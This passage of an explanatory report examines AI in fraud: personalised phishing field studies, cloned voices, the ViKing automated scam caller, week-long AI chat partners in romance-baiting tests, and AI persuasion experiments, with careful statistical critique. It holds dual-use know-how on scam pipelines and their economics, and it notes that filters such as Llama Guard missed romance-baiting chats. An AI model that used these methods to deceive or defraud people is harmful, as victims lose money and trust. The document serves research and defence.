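| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The rate for messages personalised by hand is based on only 24 clicks, so the true figure could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate. The researcher and the models worked from the same public information and chose from the same supposed senders, so the researcher must have made better use of the facts. The survey by Francia and colleagues also suggested that how a message uses its facts can matter more than how many it includes.

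### Why "almost triple" is probably too high

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate. The four rates aren't directly comparable, because the 10.0% for AI personalisation is a share of messages sent, while the other three are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, the rate for AI personalisation rises to 10.4%.

Accounts of the study also differ on the size of the increase. The paper gives a multiple of 2.74, which seems to include the messages personalised by hand. Personalised messages of both kinds got 354 clicks from 3,276 messages, and generic ones got 144 from 3,653, so the first click rate is 2.74 times the second. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4, which is 10.0% divided by 4.1%, rounded.

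A bigger problem is that the groups contained different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised message had some public information online, but about 85% of those who received a generic message had none. People without public information clicked less, perhaps because some of them rarely used their accounts. The paper's appendix makes a fairer comparison possible, because it lists the 600 people with public information who were sent generic messages. The researchers divided people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile that the AI wrote about them. All of these rates are shares of delivered messages:

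| Length of profile | Clicked, personalised by AI | Clicked, generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | none sent | 3.6% (112 of 3,106) | – |
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 1.2 |
| All with a profile | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) | 1.8 |

Among people with a profile, AI personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8 overall, by 2.1 compared with the human-written generic message and by 1.5 compared with the AI-written one. Only 32 of these people clicked on a generic message, so the true overall multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25, a modest increase, to 2.5, which is close to the published figure.

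Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal details, because the messages also differed in subject. The personalised ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. The subject can matter a good deal. In two exercises at the same university in 2024, generic password messages drew clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. A better generic message might have narrowed the gap further.

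### Why people with the most public information clicked least

People with long profiles clicked on only 6.3% of their personalised messages, about half the rate for people with shorter profiles. This is surprising, because longer profiles gave the models more facts to use. The people with long profiles don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic messages about as often as other people with profiles did. However, that last comparison is based on very few clicks.

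Czybik and colleagues think the models handled rich information badly. In their view, models given many facts paraphrased them and drifted to other subjects, which made the messages vaguer than the short, focused ones they produced by closely repeating a few facts. To test this, the researchers compared the wording at each stage and found that profiles built from more information repeated less of their sources' wording. With long profiles, 70% of messages had little or no overlap with the profile in their most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

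These differences look too small to explain why the click rate halved. The typical message also reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short one, which the researchers take as a further sign that long profiles led to less personal messages. But long profiles had more than 656 tokens (words or parts of words) and short ones had at most 476, so a typical message would contain at least 111 tokens from a long profile or at most 86 from a short one. Although many of these would be ordinary words such as "the", the messages based on long profiles may well have contained more personal detail.

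If so, they also had more chances to get something wrong. The researchers noticed that some profiles mixed up people with similar names, so a long profile could mean that the model had collected facts about several people. Someone with a prominent public role may also receive many real invitations and know what they look like. The published comparisons measure wording, not accuracy, so they can't show which explanation is right. A stronger model might use the same information better, which would make having little online more of an advantage than it was in Braunschweig.

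### Whether a real campaign would do better

Czybik and colleagues consider their click rates a low estimate. A week before the first messages, the university told staff to expect a phishing exercise and gave them training material. It instructed them to delete anything suspicious and not to click, even if they thought it was part of the exercise. The researchers cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when they had no warning. But a warning should also reduce clicks on generic messages, so it may have lowered all the rates without changing the ratio between them much.

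The researchers used AI models small enough to run on their own computers, partly to protect employees' privacy. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2% for messages personalised by hand as an upper bound on what a stronger model could achieve, but there is little reason to think a researcher with seven minutes per person reached that limit.

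The messages may have been more successful than they otherwise would have been, because the university arranged for its spam filter to let them all through. This may have made little difference at first, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested them against it. But a filter can learn to recognise a campaign once people start reporting it, and the researchers say the names of the supposed senders could have been a reliable signal. A real campaign might therefore begin with click rates like those in the study and then lose much of its audience.

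This kind of pretext may also be unusually easy to use at universities, because academics often hear from strangers about conferences and joint projects. A hospital porter or a bus driver would have more reason to wonder why a stranger had written.

### Why another test found rates above 50%

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and divided them at random into four groups of about 25. In the control group, 12% clicked on a message adapted from ordinary spam. The rate was 54% for a message written by human experts, 54% for messages that AI researched and wrote without help, and 56% for AI messages that people had checked and sometimes edited.

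These rates are far higher than those in Braunschweig, mainly because the participants had signed up for a study that would send them "targeted marketing emails", in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They more or less expected a message related to their field. Recruited participants also seem to click readily. Even the spam had a 12% click rate, about twice the rate for generic messages among Braunschweig staff with profiles. In an earlier study with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 19% to 28% clicked on the control messages.

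The participants had also told the researchers their affiliation and field, which helped the AI find the right person. Its profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. The AI models were stronger than those used in Braunschweig. GPT-4o collected the facts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the messages, and both were among the best models of 2024. Some participants were looking for the kind of opportunity the messages offered, and one was already applying for similar research programmes.

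Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed as well as human experts, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The groups were so small that the AI's true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also sent everyone the same message, about a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields. A formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert messages, and those 11 had a click rate of 72%. That leaves about 5 clicks on the 13 messages that looked as intended, a rate of 38%.

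The two studies don't contradict each other about whether people or machines write better phishing, because they tested different models against different kinds of human-written messages. In Braunschweig, a researcher who wrote to each person individually did better than small AI models. In Heiding's study, larger models did at least as well as a message that experts wrote for a whole group.

Heiding's experiment suggests that human help adds little to a good model. People edited the text of 48% of the messages in the fourth group, usually changing only a few words. This took them 2 minutes and 41 seconds a message, including fact-checking. The click rate was only 2 points higher than with AI alone, which is less than one extra click in a group of that size. When asked to explain their reactions, about 40% of participants in the two AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust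 the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

### A newer model and the cost of mistakes

In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) gave a newer Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only an email address to start from. Of 28 students who received a personalised message, 8 clicked (29%), compared with 1 of 28 who were sent a generic one. But the groups were not random, which could explain part of the difference. The students who got personalised messages had filled in a form agreeing to the use of their data, so they may have been expecting something, while the others came from a list the university supplied.

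Comparisons among the 28 personalised messages are more useful, although the numbers are tiny. Of the 14 students whose message was about something that really interested them, 7 clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14. None of the 5 students addressed by the wrong name clicked, compared with 8 of the 23 whose name was right. If names made no difference, there would still be about a 16% chance of getting no clicks from those 5, so this fits the idea that mistakes reduce clicks but doesn't prove it. Two students wrote back to correct an error, one about their name and the other about an interest they didn't have.

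Maroni also tested the stages separately and found that identifying the right person was the weakest. The model's guesses included the correct name for 91% of addresses inside one large company, but for only 56% of 152 people with personal websites or blogs. When the system had to choose between several possible identities, it was right only about half the time. In 86% of cases, the subject it picked for a message suited the profiles it had found, but it suited the real person in only 51%, because some of the profiles belonged to other people.

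The 88% accuracy in Heiding's study therefore doesn't apply to a fraudster who has only a list of email addresses. Someone with a stolen customer database, which already connects names to addresses and purchases, would have less trouble. Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a system that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but telephone numbers with 71.4%.

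None of these field tests used a model close to the best of late 2026. Heiding and colleagues measured rapid progress between 2023 and 2024. They would have left 71% of their 2024 messages unchanged, compared with 25% of the AI messages from a similar 2023 study. Ethics make it hard to repeat such tests with each new model. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study in which people rated messages that AI had written from social media posts, alongside real phishing and harmless emails. The researchers didn't send the personalised messages to the people whose posts were used, because they thought that would raise serious ethical concerns.

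### Facts that people never published under their names

The field tests used information that anyone could find by looking a person up, but AI can also work out facts that people haven't openly connected to themselves. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent pseudonymous profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, and conversations from a set of anonymous interviews. The agent searched the web and identified the people behind them with high precision. For the interviews, it took minutes per person, where a human investigator would need hours. In a blog post of the same name, Lermen adds that a handful of comments can be enough for a model to infer where someone lives, what they do and what interests them.

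Such facts could make unusually convincing anchors, because someone who has mentioned an illness or a house move only under a pseudonym may assume that no stranger could know about it. But a wrong inference would probably end the deception. The field tests did not use such facts, so they can't show whether the added credibility would outweigh the errors.

### What a click costs and who becomes worth researching

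Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised messages, roughly $100 on computing and $20 on web searches, or 3 cents a message. The 3,310 they sent cost about $99 and brought 330 clicks, or 30 cents a click. Personalising 100 messages by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes and brought 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. To match the AI's cost per click, the researcher would have had to work for about 62 cents an hour.

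A click isn't money, though. Personalising a message is worthwhile only if it costs less than it adds to the fraudster's expected takings:

cost per message < increase in click rate × share of clicks that pay × takings per victim

The increase in the click rate can come from the Braunschweig experiment. Among people with a profile, AI personalisation added about 4.5 clicks per 100 messages and personalisation by hand added about 18.4. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of phishing clicks that pay, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, where the median is 2.35%. With these figures, the rule gives the smallest amount that a fraudster would need to take from each victim:

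| How the fraudster personalises | Cost per message | Takings needed per victim |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, at average US pay ($34.55 an hour) | $4.03 | about $930 |
| By hand, at average global pay ($2.25 an hour) | $0.26 | about $61 |
| With AI | $0.03 | about $28 |

If a smaller share of clicks leads to a payment, all three amounts rise in proportion. The calculation explains why fraudsters used to save research for valuable targets. Czybik and colleagues cite a report from the security company Barracuda, which found that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Victims of bank impersonation in Britain, at about £9,200 a case, were also worth researching by hand. The AI makes the largest difference to people a fraudster could expect to get $50 or $100 from, because almost nobody would have spent seven minutes on them before.

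AI helps a fraudster with access to cheap labour less than the price of a message suggests. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack brings in $136. At that value and average global pay, each target researched by hand would add about 33 cents of profit, compared with 11 cents for each target researched by AI, because the messages written by hand worked much better. But one worker could research only eight or nine people an hour, while the AI could work through a whole customer list.

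Heiding and colleagues estimate much larger profits from AI because they use their own click rate of 54%. They assume each AI message still takes a minute of somebody's time. At average global pay and the 2.35% rate, a fraudster would make $98 an hour above his normal wage with AI, compared with $1.20 with messages written by human experts. They estimate that building the system would cost about $16,000, so he would need to contact nearly 10,000 people to break even. If 10% of people clicked instead of 54%, the profit would fall to about $14 an hour, and he would need to contact about 69,000 people to break even.

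Czybik and colleagues say AI personalisation is attractive to criminals partly because one employee's password may get them into a whole organisation. In a large organisation, however, generic messages would probably be enough. If 6% of people click on a generic message, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 employees will click is above 99%. In an office of 10, the chance is 46% with a generic message and 65% with a personalised one that 10% of people click on. Personalisation therefore helps most against small organisations and single individuals, unless filters stop the generic messages first.

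All these estimates leave out the work that follows a click. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. A fraudster who has to personally talk each victim through a bank transfer can handle only a few victims a day, however many people the AI persuades to click.

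## AI voices and long conversations in fraud

AI systems can now hold a telephone call with a target, or exchange messages for days, on a fraudster's behalf. Unlike a single message, a conversation lets the fraudster learn new true details from the target, explain away mistakes, and build a shared history.

### What a conversation adds

Suppose the fake bank caller starts with only a telephone number. On Monday he rings the woman for a "routine review" and asks where she has shopped lately. On Thursday he rings again and mentions her purchase at the garden centre. She may think the bank knows about it, forgetting that she told the caller herself.

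In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) recorded a real scammer collecting details in this way. Their system uses a language model to pose as a victim and chat with people who approach it online. In one 28-day conversation, the scammer asked about the supposed victim's age, job and routine. When told the victim tried to be in bed by 11 pm, the scammer claimed to go to bed at about 11:30. The model had made up the bedtime, but the scammer used it as he would a real one, to make the two of them seem alike.

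Such questions also help scammers decide whom to pursue. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, many of them trafficked into the work. In this kind of fraud, scammers befriend or court someone for weeks and then suggest a fake investment. One former worker said they had to find out a target's job, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to keep pursuing the target.

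Mistakes also raise less suspicion once the target trusts the deceiver. In the bank example after the data theft, a wrong card number cut the chance that the caller was genuine from 50% to about 2%. If the woman had already been 99% sure of him, the same mistake would have left her about 71% sure. Friends also forget things more often than banks do, so a friend's mistake is weaker evidence of fraud. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a language model posed as a human and chatted with people for a week. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people readily accepted an apology for being forgetful.

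### A cloned voice as a true anchor

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was speaking, because few people could imitate one well. According to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of research, an attacker can now clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of recorded speech. A cloned voice is itself a true anchor. For example, a woman may correctly notice that a caller sounds just like her sister and wrongly conclude that it is her sister.

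*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) measured how well clones pass for the original speaker. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't mention that some clips might be AI. When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

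If we treat these figures as rough probabilities, they show how much weaker a voice has become as evidence of who is calling. Suppose the woman first thinks the caller is equally likely to be her sister or an impostor. Hearing what sounds like her sister's voice makes it about 90% likely that the caller is her sister if an impostor would merely have a similar voice, but only about 55% likely if an impostor would have a clone.

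However, Barrington's listeners didn't know the speakers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. People know their relatives' voices much better, but a caller who is supposedly hurt or crying has an excuse for sounding different. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to a real attack. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends, and one member of each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except an agreed code word. The study is too small to give a success rate, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

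### Whether listeners can recognise an AI voice

A person might still avoid the fraud by noticing that the voice is artificial. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested this with the opening lines of scam calls. They wrote four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, and had two human speakers and two AI voices deliver them in both a calm and an urgent tone. The scripts included the same "ums" and pauses for all four voices. The 22 participants heard all 16 clips and labelled each one as human or AI.

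Participants were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. Bhatti and colleagues report a discernment (*d′*) of about zero, but this is hard to reconcile with the average score, which implies about −0.6 or lower. Participants may have heard a real difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. The study used only two human speakers, both reading hesitations from a script, so the result may also reflect those recordings more than AI voices in general.

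Larger studies found less extreme results. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* compared clones of real people with generic AI voices that don't copy anyone. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, asked a similar question in a survey of 4,100 US adults, where most of the recordings were scam calls. The last column here is calculated from the published averages.

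| Study and type of AI voice | AI voices labelled AI | Human voices labelled AI | Discernment (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic*, generic voices | 61% | 28% | 0.9 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic*, clones | 30% | 28% | 0.1 |
| Heiding and colleagues, several systems | 70% | 54% to 76% | −0.2 to 0.4 |

Participants in Heiding and colleagues' survey identified the most AI voices, but they also labelled most of the human callers as AI. Like Colin after his training course, they were suspicious but not good at telling real from fake. People who often used AI did no better than people who never did.

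Even if listeners recognised an AI voice, that would be only weak evidence of fraud, because real companies also use automated callers. Hearing a human voice is also no evidence that the caller is honest.

### An automated caller

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Sounds Vishy*, tested whether an AI system could conduct a whole scam call. Their system, ViKing, converted the other person's speech to text, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write a reply and read it aloud in a synthetic voice. The 240 participants, recruited online, each played a secretary at an invented company and had a page of information about it. Each received three calls from ViKing. Two were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number.

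Overall, 124 participants (52%) gave away the sensitive information. The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time:

| What participants heard beforehand | Gave away the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% (46 of 60) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% (35 of 60) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 38% (23 of 60) |
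| The same, with a video saying that scammers had targeted the company by phone | 33% (20 of 60) |

In the later rounds, some people also refused to give harmless callers public information, so part of the improvement came from general suspicion. Of the 116 who didn't give the secret away, 48 suggested sending an email or contacting a colleague instead, and ViKing then ended the call.

ViKing often invented answers to questions it had no information about. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, it made up a name and a history of meetings, and the participant hung up. In another call, it introduced itself using the participant's own name and obtained no information. Unlike the week-long partner who forgot people's names, ViKing was a stranger on a first call, so it had no established trust to make participants overlook its mistakes.

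Longer calls were slightly less successful, and Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that the extra time gave people more chances to notice something wrong. But ViKing had instructions to end the call once it had the information it was told to get, so success itself made calls shorter. The finding is therefore little evidence that long conversations make deception less likely to succeed.

After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had suspected it at once or after a few exchanges. Some of this may be hindsight, but if even half of these reports are accurate, many people gave a password or an identity number to a caller they suspected was a machine. The participants were also playing a role, and the secrets belonged to a fictional company. Someone playing a helpful secretary may share a made-up password more readily than their own, so the 52% can't be compared directly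 with the rates from earlier telephone experiments on university staff and students.

A professional ethical hacker called 20 people who had received the strongest warnings and got the Social Security number from 10 of them, while ViKing had got it from 8 of 20. With groups this small, ViKing's true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 percentage points below the professional's to 20 points above it. A ViKing scam call cost about 39 cents, which comes to 50 cents per success with unwarned people and $1.16 with the most strongly warned.

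### The story and the voice compared

The survey by Heiding and colleagues is the largest test of AI voices in fraud. The researchers randomly assigned 4,100 participants to one of 37 combinations of caller and story, and each participant judged one recording or transcript. The recordings came from six commercial voice systems or from human speakers. Some scams involved a MasterCard or Gmail account, while others asked for a donation or claimed that a grandmother or sister was in trouble.

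Across the AI versions, 16.5% of people said they would comply or were unsure. The rate varied widely by story. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, gives these odds ratios compared with the MasterCard scam:

| Story | Odds of "yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 |
| Gmail account | no clear difference |
| Donation | about 3 |
| Grandmother and the police | 3.1 |
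| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 5.33 |

The rate for the sister's call was 36.1%, so an odds ratio of 5.33 implies about 10% for the MasterCard scam. People were therefore nearly four times as likely to give one of those answers to the sister.

The comparison between the donation and the account scams is the best evidence that the story matters. The same five AI systems voiced all three, so the voices can't explain the difference. The sister's call is harder to interpret, because it changed both the story and the voice. Participants listened to a prepared recording, so they presumably heard a clone of somebody else's sister. The survey therefore didn't test how people respond when they recognise the voice of someone they love, which is when a clone should be most useful to a fraudster.

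Heiding and colleagues also found that people's ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice sounded. They conclude that the content and delivery of the message matter more than a perfect voice. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between stories, because people inclined to comply will also rate the caller as persuasive, so the two answers partly measure the same thing. The voice is also part of the delivery. A human caller who asked for a donation got a "yes" or "unsure" from 32.6% of people, compared with roughly 24% implied by the odds ratio for that story, but each combination of voice and story had only about 111 participants, so the gap may be chance.

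Answering "unsure" in a survey is also very different from making a payment. Participants in the study didn't have to answer a caller in real time and couldn't lose money. Real victims have less time to think, but they also have a reason to be careful.

The researchers estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. A single line running day and night would take 226 to 655 days to recover the development cost of about $16,000. With 100 lines calling at once, it would take two to seven days, if the fraudster could find enough people to call. Criminals already sell such software. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a kit in which an AI "bank representative" conducts the entire conversation.

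### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build the kind of trust that romance-baiting scams rely on. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of the conversation. Both partners followed the same kind of plan, adapted from real scammers' manuals but limited to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

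Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. About 46% (roughly 10 people) installed the app for the AI partner, compared with 18% (roughly 4 people) for the human. The AI partner kept summaries of earlier days, so it could refer to what people had told it. Several participants described it as a good listener, and one said talking to it was "almost addictive". Participants sent it about 70% to 80% of their messages.

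The gap in compliance is less certain than the gap in trust. Ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. The difference is unlikely to be chance if those four were all among the ten, but if no one complied with both, a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some people may have preferred the AI's productivity tool to the human's puzzle game.

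The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their job. Scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, are punished if they miss a quota. The experiment therefore shows that a 2025 model could seem more attentive than trained amateurs. Its advantage may come as much from patience and availability as from skill, but patience and availability would still help a criminal maintain hundreds of friendships at once.

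After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Yet nearly all of those who had doubts during the week had dismissed them. One had asked directly whether the partner was using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. By then the participant had heard about his job, his parents and his favourite food. Those conversations had really taken place, although the man was invented, and they made the excuse sound like something he would say.

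Software also has difficulty flagging a long friendly conversation, because nothing in it looks like fraud until somebody mentions money. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on invented conversations. The best, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of tax scams but only 2% of romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those few because of innocent remarks.

The interviews suggest that criminals had not yet automated the whole process by 2025. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their writing, translate it and draft replies. But trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to do everything. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of staff worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Senior specialists then took over to get the money, a stage insiders considered too important to leave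 to a machine. AI could therefore take over most of the labour and still leave operations limited by the people needed for the final stage.

### Real cases and reported losses

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* lists several frauds that used cloned voices. In 2019, a British energy company lost $243,000 after a caller using the cloned voice of its German chief executive pressed for quick payment to a supplier. In 2020, criminals used a company director's cloned voice to take $35 million through a bank in the United Arab Emirates.

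In the energy company's case, at least three things could have persuaded the person who paid. The voice suggested that the chief executive was really speaking. His position gave him the authority to order a payment. And paying a supplier is ordinary business, so the request needed little explanation. A single case can't show how much each contributed, because nobody knows whether the same order would have worked by email. Impersonation can work well without a voice, as it did in the Indiana emails that seemed to come from friends.

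Official loss figures have the same limitation on a larger scale. The FBI's figure of about $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 relies on complaints, so it misses unreported losses. It also depends on somebody recognising that AI was involved. Victims may not suspect AI in a well-written email, while the survey by Heiding and colleagues suggests that people often suspect that a human voice is AI. The FBI's total could therefore be too low for some kinds of fraud and too high for others.

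Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI wouldn't show how much AI had added. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year with human callers, then replaces half of them with AI and still steals $10 million. AI-related losses have risen from nothing to $5 million, but victims are no worse off. If the gang instead keeps all its human callers and adds AI callers that bring in another $5 million, AI-related losses are the same $5 million, but total losses have risen to $15 million. Complaint records also usually lack a comparison between victims whose caller knew their personal details and similar people whose caller didn't, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of personalisation.

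Romance-baiting shows how large a fraud can become without much help from AI. Spokoyny and colleagues cite an estimate, based on tracing cryptocurrency, that victims lost $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. Gressel and colleagues describe a similar sum as stolen money that criminals laundered through scam-linked accounts, an amount that may differ from victims' losses. Insiders said language models became the main tool for writing messages only in 2024, so people must have typed most of the conversations behind that money.

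## Whether personal details make AI more persuasive on opinions

When a fraudster mentions the woman's purchase at the garden centre, he is using it as evidence that he is who he claims to be. A political campaign could use the same purchase to choose an argument that will appeal to her. If it learned that she gardens, its chatbot might argue for a new reservoir by talking about hosepipe bans instead of farming. The detail would not be evidence of who runs the chatbot or whether the reservoir is a good idea.

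Higher click rates for personalised phishing don't establish that personal details make arguments more convincing, so researchers have had to test that separately. A detail that serves as evidence of the sender's identity has to appear in the message and seem private. A detail used to tailor an argument doesn't have to appear and can be as public as the recipient's age, but it has to predict what will persuade them. Knowing that someone gardens may not help with an argument about hosepipe bans, because gardeners may care no more about them than anyone else does.

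### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind also received demographic information about the participant. The researchers then measured how far participants agreed with their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a person who had no such information:

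| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal information | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% |

In the version published in 2025, with 900 participants, the last figure is 81.2%. It compares GPT-4 given personal details with a human given none, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without them, although people often quote it as the effect of personalisation. The effect of the details alone is the difference between the last two rows. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with the details as without them (1.817 divided by 1.213). The *p* value for this comparison is 0.04, which implies that the true increase could be anywhere from about 2% to 120%.

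The odds also describe shifts along a scale of agreement, not people switching sides. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the published result as a 64.4% success rate, which is the odds of 1.812 to 1 written as a probability. This is the chance that GPT-4 does better than a human opponent when the two don't tie, not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

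### A much larger test

Other researchers had already found that personal details helped less. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political microtargeting by having a language model tailor messages to facts about each recipient, and found that this made the messages little more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that AI messages changed attitudes, but tailored messages did not do much better than a single generic one.

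*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words. In the later experiments, they also received nine facts about the participant, such as age, education and party.

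Personalisation increased the effect of a conversation by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods of personalising added more than 1 point. The typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal information made it about 5% more persuasive. Other changes made a larger difference:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
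| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The second row is an estimate from the trend across models of different sizes. The fourth applies to open models from Meta, and the same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. The last row compares two versions of one model that were probably the same size but were trained differently after the first stage. These gains come from different comparisons, so adding them wouldn't give a reliable total.

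The result is closer to Salvi's than the headline figures make it look. If opinions on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to about 3% higher odds, just inside the 2% to 120% range for GPT-4's gain from personal information. The smaller study may have overestimated a small effect, as small studies with a significant result often do.

### Why a profile may add so little

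An invented example shows how even a useful profile can produce only a small gain. Suppose the campaign has two arguments for the reservoir. Half of voters would move 6 points on hearing the first and 4 on hearing the second, and the other half would do the reverse. Picking an argument at random would move voters 5 points on average, and always picking the better one would move them 6. If voters' demographics let the campaign pick correctly 60% of the time, the average would be 5.2 points, only 0.2 more than picking at random.

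In a conversation, the chatbot can use both arguments. It can also respond to what the woman says, so a model that starts without a profile may soon have much of the same information. Conversations in the 2025 study lasted seven turns on average, which gave models without a profile plenty of chances to pick up that information. But participants in Salvi's experiment also talked to the AI, so the difference between a conversation and a single message can't fully explain why the results differ.

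The quality of the writing matters too. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, chosen because they had produced the most changes of opinion in Salvi's debates. They planned the sample size around an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, calculated from Salvi's odds. GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. A small model they trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model had before that training. Every model's texts were personalised, so the experiment didn't measure how much personalisation added, but it evidently wasn't enough to make GPT-4's texts persuasive.

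Some studies that favour personalisation measured how persuasive people found a message, rather than whether it changed their opinions. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four such studies by Sandra Matz and others, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's preferences had more influence than generic ones. Other researchers summarise these findings as higher ratings of persuasiveness. A reader may find a message convincing, perhaps because it suits people like them, without changing their opinion.

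Facts such as age and party may also be the wrong kind of data. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot signals from people's bodies instead. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size while the chatbot argued against opinions they held. At first, they didn't know the chatbot could receive these measurements. Across the experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the signals and in 12 of 46 when it didn't.

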